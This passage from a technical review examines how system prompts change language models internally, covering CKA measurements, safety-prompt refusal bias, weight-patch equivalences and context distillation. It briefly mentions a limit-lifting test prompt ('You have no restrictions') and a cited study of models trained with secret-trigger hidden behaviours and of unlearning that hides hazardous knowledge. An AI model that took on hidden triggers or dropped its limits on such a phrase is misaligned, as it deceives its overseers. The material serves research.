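Model size alone doesn't predict penetration. It rose with size in the Llama family, but levelled off at about 20% in Qwen2.5 and hardly differed between the two Gemma 2 models. The Llama trend is based on three models, and the middle one, Nemotron Nano, is a reasoning model that Nvidia built on Llama 3.1, so its extra training may have contributed.

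The position of the main change varied too. The steepest fall in CKA came within the first 6% of the layers in Mistral and InternLM, and within the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and the smaller Qwen models. Usama and Chang attribute such differences to architecture and training, but note that each family wraps system prompts in its own chat template, which could partly account for them.

The overall figures for the 14 smaller models average 33%, while their figures for the five categories average 27%, so the overall figures aren't simple averages of the category figures. Usama and Chang define a model's penetration as the average over its 20 prompts, yet the overall values for these models all correspond to a whole number of layers, such as 22 of 32 in OLMo 2. They probably averaged the CKA values over all prompts first and then counted the layers below 0.95. A few strong personas can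 then bring a layer's average below the threshold, which would explain the higher overall figures.

Usama and Chang measured how much the wording of a model's replies to the same query differed between system prompts. Models with higher penetration tended to give more varied replies, with a rank correlation of 0.76. But the models differed much less in this variation than in penetration. OLMo 2's penetration was 16 times as high as SmolLM2's, while their variation scores were 0.683 and 0.493. A system prompt can evidently change a model's wording a great deal while CKA stays above 0.95 in nearly every layer.

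### Do models act on safety prompts?

Usama and Chang base their conclusion about safety on three results. A probe could identify the system prompt's category at every layer, so the information was present. CKA stayed near 1 for safety prompts, so the model apparently made little use of that information. Replacing the states at the layers with the lowest CKA changed the model's output, so prompts seemed to take effect at those layers.

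The missing uniform shifts are a serious problem for the second step. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied the last-token states of eight 7-billion-parameter chat models on matched harmful and harmless queries, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The states already separated the two kinds of query without a system prompt, and safety prompts didn't noticeably improve the separation. The safety prompts moved the states for both kinds of query in similar directions, partly towards refusal.

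Large changes in behaviour accompanied these shifts. Orca 2 complied with 54% of the harmful queries without a safety prompt and with 2% under Llama 2's standard safety prompt. The same prompt raised Llama 2's refusals of harmless queries from 4% to 21%. A high CKA doesn't rule out such changes, because a safety prompt that shifts every state by the same vector has a CKA of 1.

Zheng and colleagues' result doesn't apply directly here, because they found a shift at the last token that is common to many queries, whereas Usama and Chang compared the tokens within one query. If a safety prompt shifts the states of all of a query's tokens equally, CKA doesn't detect the change. If it mainly shifts the last token's state, CKA can detect the change, but the many unchanged tokens may keep the score high. Measuring the last token's states over a mixture of harmful and harmless queries would show more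 directly what a safety prompt does before the model decides whether to refuse.

Current models also respond to safety prompts in a way that resembles a shift. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, d′, from its reluctance to refuse, c:

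d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A prompt that makes the model refuse more of both safe and unsafe requests lowers c and does not change d′.

System prompts changed the models' threshold for refusing (c) much more than their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones (d′). On average, c fell from 0.553 under prompts that told the models to answer to 0.302 under prompts that told them to refuse, and it fell in all 13 models. With d′ at about its average of 2.37, this drop corresponds to refusing 81% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe requests instead of 4%. Clearer instructions also made the models refuse more, but didn't reliably improve their ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. The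 evidence for the three commercial models comes from only 28 to 30 requests each. Behaviour alone can't show what happens inside the models, but shifting their internal states towards refusal for all requests would produce this pattern.

### What a CKA above 0.95 can hide

CKA is also insensitive to small changes of other kinds. Usama and Chang prove that its distance from 1 grows with the square of the change in the states. If a persona lowers a layer's CKA to 0.92, the same kind of change at half the size lowers it only to about 0.98. Of these two values, only 0.92 is low enough for the layer to count towards penetration, so a prompt with half the effect can have a penetration of zero.

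To justify the threshold, they calculated CKA under identical prompts and obtained 0.997 ± 0.003. They state that 0.95 is about 300 standard deviations below this, but on their own figures it is about 16:

(0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 ≈ 16.

That is still enough to rule out chance for the layers they count as changed. By the same calculation, 0.98 is almost 6 standard deviations below, so some of the layers they count as unchanged have probably changed too.

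Queries are also short, and standard CKA is biased upwards when there are few points in many dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that it can approach 1 even for unrelated random data. An approximation they quote gives a score of about 0.995 for two unrelated sets of 20 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates. The distortion should be smaller for real states, which concentrate in far fewer directions than random vectors. It can hide a weak change, but it affects personas as well as safety prompts, so it is unlikely to have created the gap between the categories. Murphy and colleagues recommend a corrected version that stays near zero for unrelated data, but Usama and Chang give the uncorrected formula.

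CKA also depends mostly on the directions in which the states vary most. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) removed the directions with the least variation from the states of the language model BERT and measured how well a probe could still read a text's sentiment. CKA tracked how much the probe's accuracy fell less well than two other measures. Usama and Chang suggest that a model can refuse by changing its states along a single direction. If the states otherwise vary little along that direction, CKA is a poor way to detect the change.

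Usama and Chang checked CKA against two other measures. It agreed almost perfectly with Procrustes distance, which also rotates one set of states to fit the other before comparing them, so both measures can miss the same changes. CKA had almost no correlation (0.03) with cosine similarity, which compares the states directly and can detect a shift. Usama and Chang expected this because cosine similarity doesn't capture how the tokens relate to one another. The low correlation would also appear if many prompts caused shifts that CKA ignores.

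### The probe, the permissive prompt and the patching test

The probe had to identify a prompt's category from the difference between the model's state with the prompt and its state without it. Across 100 queries and 19 prompts, it was right 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 21% for guessing. Usama and Chang used ordinary five-fold cross-validation and don't mention keeping any prompts out of training. If the same 19 prompts appeared in both training and testing, the probe could have succeeded by learning each prompt's effect on the states, without finding any general sign of a safety instruction. Training it on three safety prompts and testing it on a fourth would show whether it can recognize a safety prompt it hasn't seen.

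High probe accuracy also fits a shift. If a safety prompt adds nearly the same vector to the states for every query, a linear probe can easily detect that vector, while the centring in CKA removes whatever part of it is common to a query's tokens. The contrast between high probe accuracy and high CKA could then come from the difference between the two measures, rather than from a model that encodes an instruction without using it.

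Usama and Chang also plotted CKA layer by layer for the permissive prompt "You have no restrictions" and for the three real safety prompts. The two curves had an average correlation of 0.997, and they infer from this that the opposite instructions use the same computational pathways. But correlation compares only the shapes of the curves. If CKA falls by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 in three layers under one prompt, and by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 under another, the correlation is exactly 1 although the second effect is twice as large.

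Even identical CKA values wouldn't show identical computation, because moving the states towards refusal can lower CKA by the same amount as moving them equally far in the opposite direction. Usama and Chang don't report these correlations for other pairs of categories, such as safety and domain prompts. Without that comparison, the 0.997 correlation may only mean that some layers change more easily than others under any system prompt.

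The patching test is the only causal evidence of the three. For each model, Usama and Chang took the five layers with the lowest CKA and replaced their states with those from a run without a system prompt. They then did the same with the five layers with the highest CKA. Patching the low-CKA layers changed the output more in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, it moved the score by more than 0.42, while patching the high-CKA layers moved it by less than 0.03.

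The score was the share of output lines that looked like code, measured on ten programming tasks such as reversing a string. The result is good evidence that the low-CKA layers matter for the form of an answer, but weak evidence about safety, because the tasks were harmless and the test didn't count refusals. The test's design also partly guarantees the contrast between layers, since swapping in a state from a run without the system prompt can't do much where the prompt barely changed that state. An equivalent test for safety prompts would use harmful requests, choose layers by a measure that detects shifts, and check whether restoring the states from a run without the prompt makes the model comply again.

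## Rewriting a prompt as a change to the weights

A system prompt's effect on any single token can be written as a change to the model's weights, although the actual weights stay fixed. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Learning without training* for a transformer block, meaning one attention layer and the MLP that follows it. Running the block with a context gives exactly the same output as making a small change to the MLP's weights and running the block without the context. However, each token needs a different change, so the theorem doesn't turn a prompt into a permanent edit of the model.

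### The patch for one token

Take one token of the user's question under the system prompt "Answer only in French". Let a be the attention output at that token when the system prompt is missing, and let d be the difference that the system prompt makes. With the prompt, the attention output is a + d. The MLP's first step is to multiply this vector by a weight matrix W, which gives

W(a + d) = Wa + Wd.

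Without the prompt, the MLP receives only a. To get the same result, W needs a change ΔW for which (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wd, so ΔW must turn a into Wd. This matrix does so:

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

To check it, multiply by a. The product aᵀa is the squared length |a|², which cancels the denominator:

ΔW a = (Wd)(aᵀa) / |a|² = Wd

Every later step of the MLP then works with the same numbers as before, so the output is the same too.

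The patch ΔW is a column vector, Wd, times a row vector, aᵀ. A matrix of this form has rank 1. Whatever vector x it multiplies, the result points along Wd, and only its size depends on x:

ΔW x = Wd × (a · x) / |a|²

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let a = (2, 0) and d = (0, 1). Multiplying d as a column by a as a row gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Dividing by |a|² = 4 gives ΔW, with rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). ΔW times a is (0, 1), so the patched matrix W + ΔW turns (2, 0) into (2, 1), which is a + d.

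In a real block the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the difference d is missing there as well. Dherin and colleagues therefore add d to the MLP's final bias, a vector of constants added to its output. This second patch acts like a steering vector at that token. They computed both patches for every layer of a 10-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, and the patched model's intermediate outputs matched the original's to about one part in a million.

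### Why each token needs its own patch

The same ΔW does nothing at another token with a = (0, 2), because the second row gives 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0 and the first row also gives 0. If the system prompt should add (0, 1) at this token too, we need a different patch, with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.5).

The formula for ΔW x shows why. The patch affects another token only to the extent that the token's attention output overlaps with a, and it always pushes in the same direction, Wd. In a real model, the attention outputs of two tokens usually overlap somewhat, so the patch for one would have some effect on the other, but generally of the wrong size and in the wrong direction. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) makes this explicit by giving each position in the sequence its own rank-1 update.

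The theorem's patch only has to get one vector right, and a rank-1 matrix can always move one vector to any other, whatever caused the move. So the theorem doesn't show that prompts have simple effects, even though a rank-1 change is the simplest change a matrix can undergo. Dherin and colleagues point out that their result holds for untrained networks, and for other layers that read a context, such as recurrent ones.

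The patch isn't the only solution either. In the example, a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 7) works equally well for the first token, because the 7 is multiplied by zero. Dherin and colleagues chose the one patch whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. They call the update implicit because the model never computes or applies it.

### Gemma, Falcon and other modern models

The original proof relied on the bias at the end of the MLP, which many current models don't have. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and others. In Gemma, two matrices multiply the MLP's input, and each gets a rank-1 patch of the same form as before. Changing the trained scaling factors that multiply the MLP's output makes up for the missing bias. In Llama, a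 patch to the MLP's last matrix does this instead. In mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative MLPs per layer, the correction can be divided among the active ones.

To patch a whole model, researchers first run it with the prompt and record every layer's output. They then run it without the prompt and patch each layer's weights in turn, from the bottom up, so that the layer reproduces its recorded output. The patches save no computation, because finding them requires running the model with the prompt anyway.

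They tested this on Gemma 3 1B with prompts such as a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars by a slightly annoyed robot. Before each token, they calculated new patches to replace the prompt and everything the model had written so far. At standard numerical precision, the patched model produced the same token as the original every time. In bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, because the method divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version raised agreement to 100%, and Falcon 7B reached 100% without it. One prompt asked for a text without the letter "e", but both the original and patched models used the letter. This was the expected result, because the patches reproduce what a prompt does to the model, including its failures.

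Goldwaser and colleagues caution that being able to rewrite a context as a change of weights doesn't show that the model works by making such a change. Infinitely many sets of patches produce the same output. In theory, patching the last layer alone could reproduce the prompt's entire effect, although this was numerically unreliable in practice. A patch's location is therefore not evidence of where in the network the prompt takes effect.

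### One edit for many tokens

A permanent edit has to work for every token, including untested ones. In the small example, a single matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) adds the required (0, 1) to both tokens. But if a third token has a = (2, 2) and also needs (0, 1), that matrix adds (0, 2), twice the right amount. No single matrix is exact for all three tokens. The matrix with the smallest total squared error has rows (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3), and it adds (0, 2/3) to each of the first two tokens and (0, 4/3) to the third.

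Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, used this kind of compromise to build reusable edits. They collected a and d for many tokens from a few examples of a task and solved for the matrix with the smallest total error:

ΔW = (Σᵢ W dᵢ aᵢᵀ) Z⁻¹, where Z = Σᵢ aᵢ aᵢᵀ

The sum, called a thought matrix, contains one rank-1 term per token, so its rank is usually much higher than 1. The accompanying thought vector replaces the bias patches and is the average of all the dᵢ. Stolfo and colleagues used essentially the same method to compute steering vectors, and here it gives the best single vector in the least-squares sense.

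They fitted the edits layer by layer in Gemma 3 1B, using 5 or 10 examples for most tasks. They then tested the edited model without the instruction. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Task | Original model with the instruction | Edited model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translate a French word into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
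| Translate a Spanish word into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a value in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |

The edit also worked for rewriting toxic comments. About 6% of the edited model's rewrites were still toxic, roughly the same as with the instruction, but they were less similar in meaning to human rewrites (a similarity score of 62.2, compared with 68.1 with the instruction).

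Some of these figures make the method look better than it is. The arithmetic scores are the highest reached at any of ten training steps, each tested on only 20 new problems. The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, so a nearly correct translation still scores high, while the capitals had to match exactly. This difference may account for part of the gap between 95% and 47.6%.

The dictionary test showed the edit's main weakness, which is that it works less well when questions are reworded. Mazzawi and colleagues fitted the edit using questions in a few fixed wordings, such as one that ends "equals". When they asked for the same 32 entries in other words, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7%. With four entries, it fell from 100% to 83.3%. They attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible given the formula. A few short examples supply far fewer vectors aᵢ than the model has dimensions,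 so they don't determine how the edit should act in the remaining directions, and a new wording probably moves the model's states partly into those directions. A written prompt has less of this problem because the model computes a new query for each token and uses it to attend to the stored prompt again.

Later methods spread the correction more widely. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) trains patches to replace worked examples in a prompt. It found that the corrections were distributed over different layers and directions, and that the size of a layer's patch was not closely related to the number of directions it used. The less ambitious *PatchKV* (2026) keeps part of the prompt in the key-value cache and fits a weight patch to make up for the entries that compression has removed. In-Context Compilation, another recent method, writes the shift that a context causes in the activations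 directly into the weights, according to *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026). The older alternative is context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce its own prompted answers.

### Is in-context learning gradient descent?

The weight-update theorem grew out of the bolder claim that a model in effect trains itself on the examples in its prompt. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can produce the result of one such step without changing any weights.

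Suppose the prompt contains two examples of the rule y = 2x, namely (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the answer to x = 3. A learner that predicts y = wx and starts at w = 0 would, after one gradient step with learning rate η, have

w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

With η = 0.1, this gives w = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1 and a prediction of 3. A second step would raise w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, closer to the right answer of 6.

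A linear attention head, which is an attention head without the softmax, outputs Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q). If each example's key is xᵢ, its value is ηyᵢ and the query is the new x, the output is η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢx, which is the learner's prediction after one step. Von Oswald and colleagues reported that training small transformers on such problems produces this solution, and they proposed that language models learn from prompts in a similar way.

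The proposal has less support in language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the supporting experiments used models trained specifically to learn from examples, and that the hand-constructed weights had properties that real language models lack. They also found that examples in the prompt changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities differently than gradient descent did. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

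Dherin and colleagues review experiments with wrong labels, which give mixed evidence on whether a model in effect trains on the examples in its prompt. Min and others found that random labels on the examples did little harm to a model's accuracy, which would be odd if the model were training on those labels. Wei and others later found that larger models do learn from switched labels.

Dherin and colleagues make their own version of the claim by showing that, as a model takes in a context token by token, each small change to the patch for a given query has the form of a gradient step. They concede that this is pure algebra. For any sequence of changes Gᵢ to a matrix, one can define an error whose gradient step is exactly Gᵢ, so the form alone doesn't show that the model is learning. Their regression experiments provide better evidence. The patches pointed in nearly the same direction as the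 updates from fine-tuning on the same examples, and they reduced the error at a similar rate. They also recover one ordinary gradient step exactly in linear attention with suitably chosen weights.

Transformers can carry out gradient descent within a single run, and small ones trained on regression seem to do so. No one has shown that language models do this when reading ordinary text, and theoretical work still relies on weights set by hand, as in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026). The question hardly arises for most system prompts. "Answer only in French", for example, contains no pairs of inputs and answers, so there is no error for a gradient step to reduce.

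### What a prefix cannot change

Every prompt has an equivalent weight patch at each token, but some changes to the weights have no equivalent prompt. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) identified such changes by studying prefix tuning, which places trained vectors in front of the input at every layer. Any written prompt could be expressed as such a prefix, so the limits of prefix tuning also apply to system prompts.

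The limit arises because a prefix scales down the attention weights of all other tokens by the same factor. If a head attends three times as much to "sky" as to "blue", no prefix in that layer can make it attend more to "blue". Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that compute the queries and keys, which determine the attention scores.

Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, with one layer and one attention head, to sort ten digits in ascending order. It sorted 91% of sequences correctly. After full fine-tuning on descending order, it sorted 85% correctly in that order. With a trained prefix instead of fine-tuning, it scored 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't make it attend to the largest first.

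Prefixes worked very well when the model already had the necessary skill. Another small model was trained on a mix of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Without a prefix, it performed one of them at random. A trained prefix made it perform the desired one between 90% and 98% of the time. In a 40-layer model with the same training, a prefix combined two skills, sorting up and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix scored only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. On this evidence, a prompt mainly selects and combines skills a model has already learned.

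*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory, which treats a trained model as a Bayesian predictor and a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks it now faces. In this theory, some target tasks require a change of weights because no prompt can bring them about.

The limit on attention holds only within one layer, for given inputs. A prefix changes a layer's outputs, and the next layer computes its attention scores from them. A system prompt that tells the model to focus on dates can therefore shift attention towards the dates in a document, but only in the layers above the one where it first has an effect. Petrov and colleagues worked out the case of two attention layers with no MLP between them. In that case, the prefix adds terms to the score between two tokens,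 each depending on only one of the tokens. It can also weaken the part of the score that depends on the pair, but only fine-tuning can change how the two tokens interact. Large language models have dozens of layers and have learned many skills, so a limit that is decisive in a one-layer sorting model may seldom matter in them.

### Universality as a reply

A few months later, the same three researchers published a result that seems to contradict the first. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that, with the right prefix, a single attention head can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to sequence length.

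*Ask, and it shall be given*, a paper on the theory of prompting, goes further by showing that a single transformer of fixed size can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt for each. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) obtains short prompts for continuous functions by using an eight-layer transformer whose first layer has a specially chosen activation function.

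Prompts can steer at least one model to any function, but there can still be many models that they can't steer this way. Petrov's sorter is one of them. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs another case, in which two training examples share a token and no trained prompt can make a one-layer transformer with fixed weights get both right.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for specially designed weights. They showed that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous ones. Their prompts make the layer imitate a classical statistical method, kernel regression, which predicts

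f(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Here the yᵢ are stored answers, and K is large when the query x is close to the stored input xᵢ. This is the attention formula with K in place of the exponentiated scores. The prompt serves as a table of answers, and the head outputs their weighted average, with more weight on answers whose inputs are closer to x.

That also explains why the proof doesn't conflict with the limit on relative attention. The query can take its whole answer from the prompt, so it doesn't matter how attention divides among the other tokens. It matters in the sorting task because the answer has to come from the digits in the input. Storing answers also takes a lot of capacity. Hsu and Lai find a trade-off between the number of prompt vectors, their length and the width of the network, and a table of answers to every possible user message would be impossibly large.

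Their prompts are also made of freely chosen vectors, whereas a developer can choose only words. In the earlier paper, Petrov and colleagues tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they instead adjusted a single vector in the same position, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without exhausting the possibilities.

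## Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

At any single token, some change to the weights can reproduce a prompt's effect, but ordinary fine-tuning may not find it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, put a few worked examples in a model's prompt, fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same examples, and compared the activations. The activations differed, most of all in the middle layers. If models learned from a prompt by an internal form of gradient descent, the two versions should have processed a new question in much the same way.

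The prompts contained pairs of inputs and answers but no system prompt. Mishra and colleagues suggest that an instruction could count as a kind of demonstration, but they tested only demonstrations, so their results apply to system prompts by analogy at best.

### Where the activations differ

The models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, had 1 to 4 billion parameters and 16 to 36 layers. Mishra and colleagues ran a prompted and a fine-tuned version of each model on 100 test samples from several datasets, including film reviews to label as positive or negative and news articles to sort by topic. The prompted version read the examples before each question, while the fine-tuned version read only the question. At every layer, they compared the two versions' attention outputs at the answer tokens using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular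 ones.

The prompted and fine-tuned versions were more similar on average near the first and last layers than in the middle. Mishra and colleagues expect the outer layers to process tokens individually and the middle layers to process the set of examples as a whole. The Llama models that Sia and colleagues tested on translation also stopped needing the prompt around the middle layers. The two versions therefore seem to differ most in the layers where a prompted model identifies its task.

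This doesn't prove that prompting and fine-tuning work by different mechanisms, since different activations can lead to the same answer. Fine-tuning on very few examples also often produced a less accurate model than prompting did, so part of the difference may come from comparing a model that has picked up the task with one that hasn't.

### Matching the activations first

Mishra and colleagues then trained models to imitate their own prompted activations. For each training example, the model first answered the question with the other examples in its prompt, and the researchers recorded the attention outputs at every layer and answer token. They then removed the examples, fed the model the question with the same answer, and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared distance between the new attention outputs and the recorded ones. In the earlier notation, the layer had to produce w·A + (1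 − w)·B without the prompt that supplied A. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the correct answers in the ordinary way.

Both steps use the same few examples and train only LoRA matrices, which are small additions to the frozen weights in the attention layers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base with four examples.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning only | Matching only | Matching, then fine-tuning |
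|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST2) | 85.4 | 65.2 | 82.7 | 90.4 |
| True-or-false questions | 66.0 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| School arithmetic | 76.4 | 70.9 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Algebra | 60.4 | 50.4 | 47.8 | 55.3 |
| Science questions, written answers | 37.5 | 35.0 | 6.9 | 40.8 |

On film reviews, matching before fine-tuning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 25 points and put it ahead of the prompted model. The fine-tuning result is unstable, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points over five runs, but the gain is more than twice that. Prompting stayed ahead on the true-or-false questions and algebra. It also stayed ahead in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which labelled 77.0% of the film reviews correctly with eight examples in the prompt and 64.7% after matching and fine-tuning.

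Mishra and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence agrees with its accuracy. The expected calibration error sorts n answers into groups by confidence:

error = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Each group g has n_g answers, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. On the film reviews, the error was 0.13 for the prompted model, 0.22 after fine-tuning, and 0.06 after matching and fine-tuning.

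Across all the experiments, models whose activations were closer to the prompted activations tended to be better calibrated. But on the film reviews, matching alone gave the highest error, 0.28, so the good calibration there came from combining the two steps.

Fine-tuning alone changed the weights in almost entirely different directions from training that began with matching. Mishra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone practically can't reach the directions that matching produces. This is hard to judge from the overlap, because two random sets of eight directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions would overlap by less than 1%. Models trained with both steps shared about 39% of their directions with models trained with matching only, but their fine-tuning had started from the matched weights. The accuracy figures are better evidence that matching supplies something the correct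 answers alone don't.

### When training amounts to steering

Some fine-tuning changes a model much more simply. Sinii and others found in 2025 that adding one trained vector to the residual stream at each layer could match full fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and kept all the original weights fixed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B needs 28 such vectors of 3,584 numbers each, for a total of about 100,000 numbers, while the model itself has more than 7 billion weights.

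To find out what such vectors do, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained one vector at a time and tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. Training a vector at most layers improved the results. Several single vectors matched the full set when the model always chose the most probable token, but none did when it sampled tokens at random. A single vector may therefore make the right behaviour the most likely one, but not likely enough for the model to choose it consistently when sampling.

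The last layer's vector closed more than half the gap between the original Qwen model and the fully trained one. No later layer processes this vector, so it acts almost directly on the token scores. It made the word "To" more likely, mainly as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the original model's answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. By these figures, adding that one word produces over a third of the improvement from full training.

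The vector one layer earlier also made the model more likely to use words such as "calculations" in place of "solution". It worked mainly through the MLP and did not change the attention patterns, whereas a written prompt can act only through attention.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last layer's vector favoured "Step" but closed only a modest part of the gap. The tests also covered only mathematics, where the models may already have had most of the skill and needed help using it. Training that adds new facts probably requires more than a constant vector.

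### What instruction tuning leaves in place

Sinii and colleagues moved their vectors between related models to see whether other training had altered the directions the vectors rely on. Vectors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, and transfer the other way gave 28%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the figures were 94% and 38%. Instruction tuning evidently kept much of what the base model's vectors relied on, but vectors trained after it depended partly on something new. Transfer did not always help, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did without any vectors.

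*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual MLP neurons before and after fine-tuning. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, at a strength that depends on the text. In a case study of models that had learned hidden behaviours, such as responding to a secret trigger, fine-tuning reused functions that the neurons already had from pre-training. Most methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge also seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. These models had unusual training, so the results are only indirect evidence about instruction tuning, but they fit the earlier finding that post-training gave base models a better way to use task information they already had.

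### Training a system prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. In the standard form, which *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes, the same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher gets the prompt, and the student learns to copy its outputs. Mishra and colleagues' matching step is similar but copies activations instead.

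Older versions train the student on answers that the teacher wrote, so the student gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answer without the prompt. The teacher, with the prompt, then gives its own probabilities for every token of that answer. Training minimises the average divergence over the T tokens:

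loss = (1/T) Σₜ KL(student without the prompt ‖ teacher with the prompt)

This is the KL divergence from the persona experiments, with the student's probabilities first. If the student gives a word a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, that word adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05), or about 1.15, to the divergence, and training lowers the student's probability for it.

Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts, one for answering medical questions and one for recognising harmful text. Llama 3.2 3B answered 59.4% of the medical questions correctly without the prompt and 66.4% with it. After distillation, it answered 76.3% correctly without the prompt using the new method and 71.0% using the older one. The new method also beat the written prompt in the five other combinations of model and task.

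A distilled model has an advantage over a prompted one because it was trained on questions from the same dataset as the test. In the maths and game experiments, Ye and colleagues also reported the score of whichever training checkpoint did best on the test, which favours trained models. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two tasks with prompts optimised for each model and averaged the scores of the last three checkpoints. In seven of eight cases, the original model with its prompt did better than the distilled model without it.

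Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when a distilled model is given its old prompt again. If the weights had fully absorbed the prompt, adding it should make no difference. The table shows Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on medical questions.

| Version | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 73.2% |
| Distilled | 74.8% | 65.3% |
| Distilled with a consistency term | 74.7% | 75.3% |

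After distillation, adding the prompt turned 15.7% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern, in which its own prompt made an accurate model worse, in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. In others, including the same Llama model on harmful text, the prompt still helped.

This can happen because the training objective compares the teacher only with the student that lacks the prompt, so it doesn't constrain what the student does when the prompt is present. The consistency term also penalises differences between the student's outputs with and without the prompt. Adding it reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations. Some of the overturned answers in the maths and game tests would have changed anyway because the models sampled their answers at random, but the medical test had no such randomness.

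Wang and colleagues also fed Qwen3-4B-Instruct the same answer with and without the prompt on 16 puzzles from the game Sokoban, and compared the hidden states. In the original model, the two sets of states became less similar from the middle layers onwards. Distillation reduced the difference but didn't remove it, and adding the prompt back still cut the share of puzzles solved from 51.8% to 40.6%. With the consistency term, the cosine similarity between the states stayed above about 0.997 in every layer, and the model solved 50.5% of puzzles with the prompt. This analysis covers one model and one task, and every model in the study was trained only once.

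### Storage, reach and context length

A prompt's effect ends when its tokens leave the context, whereas fine-tuning stores its effect in the weights, which process every input. A developer can keep the change in separate LoRA matrices and unload them, but while the matrices are loaded, they also apply to unrelated requests.

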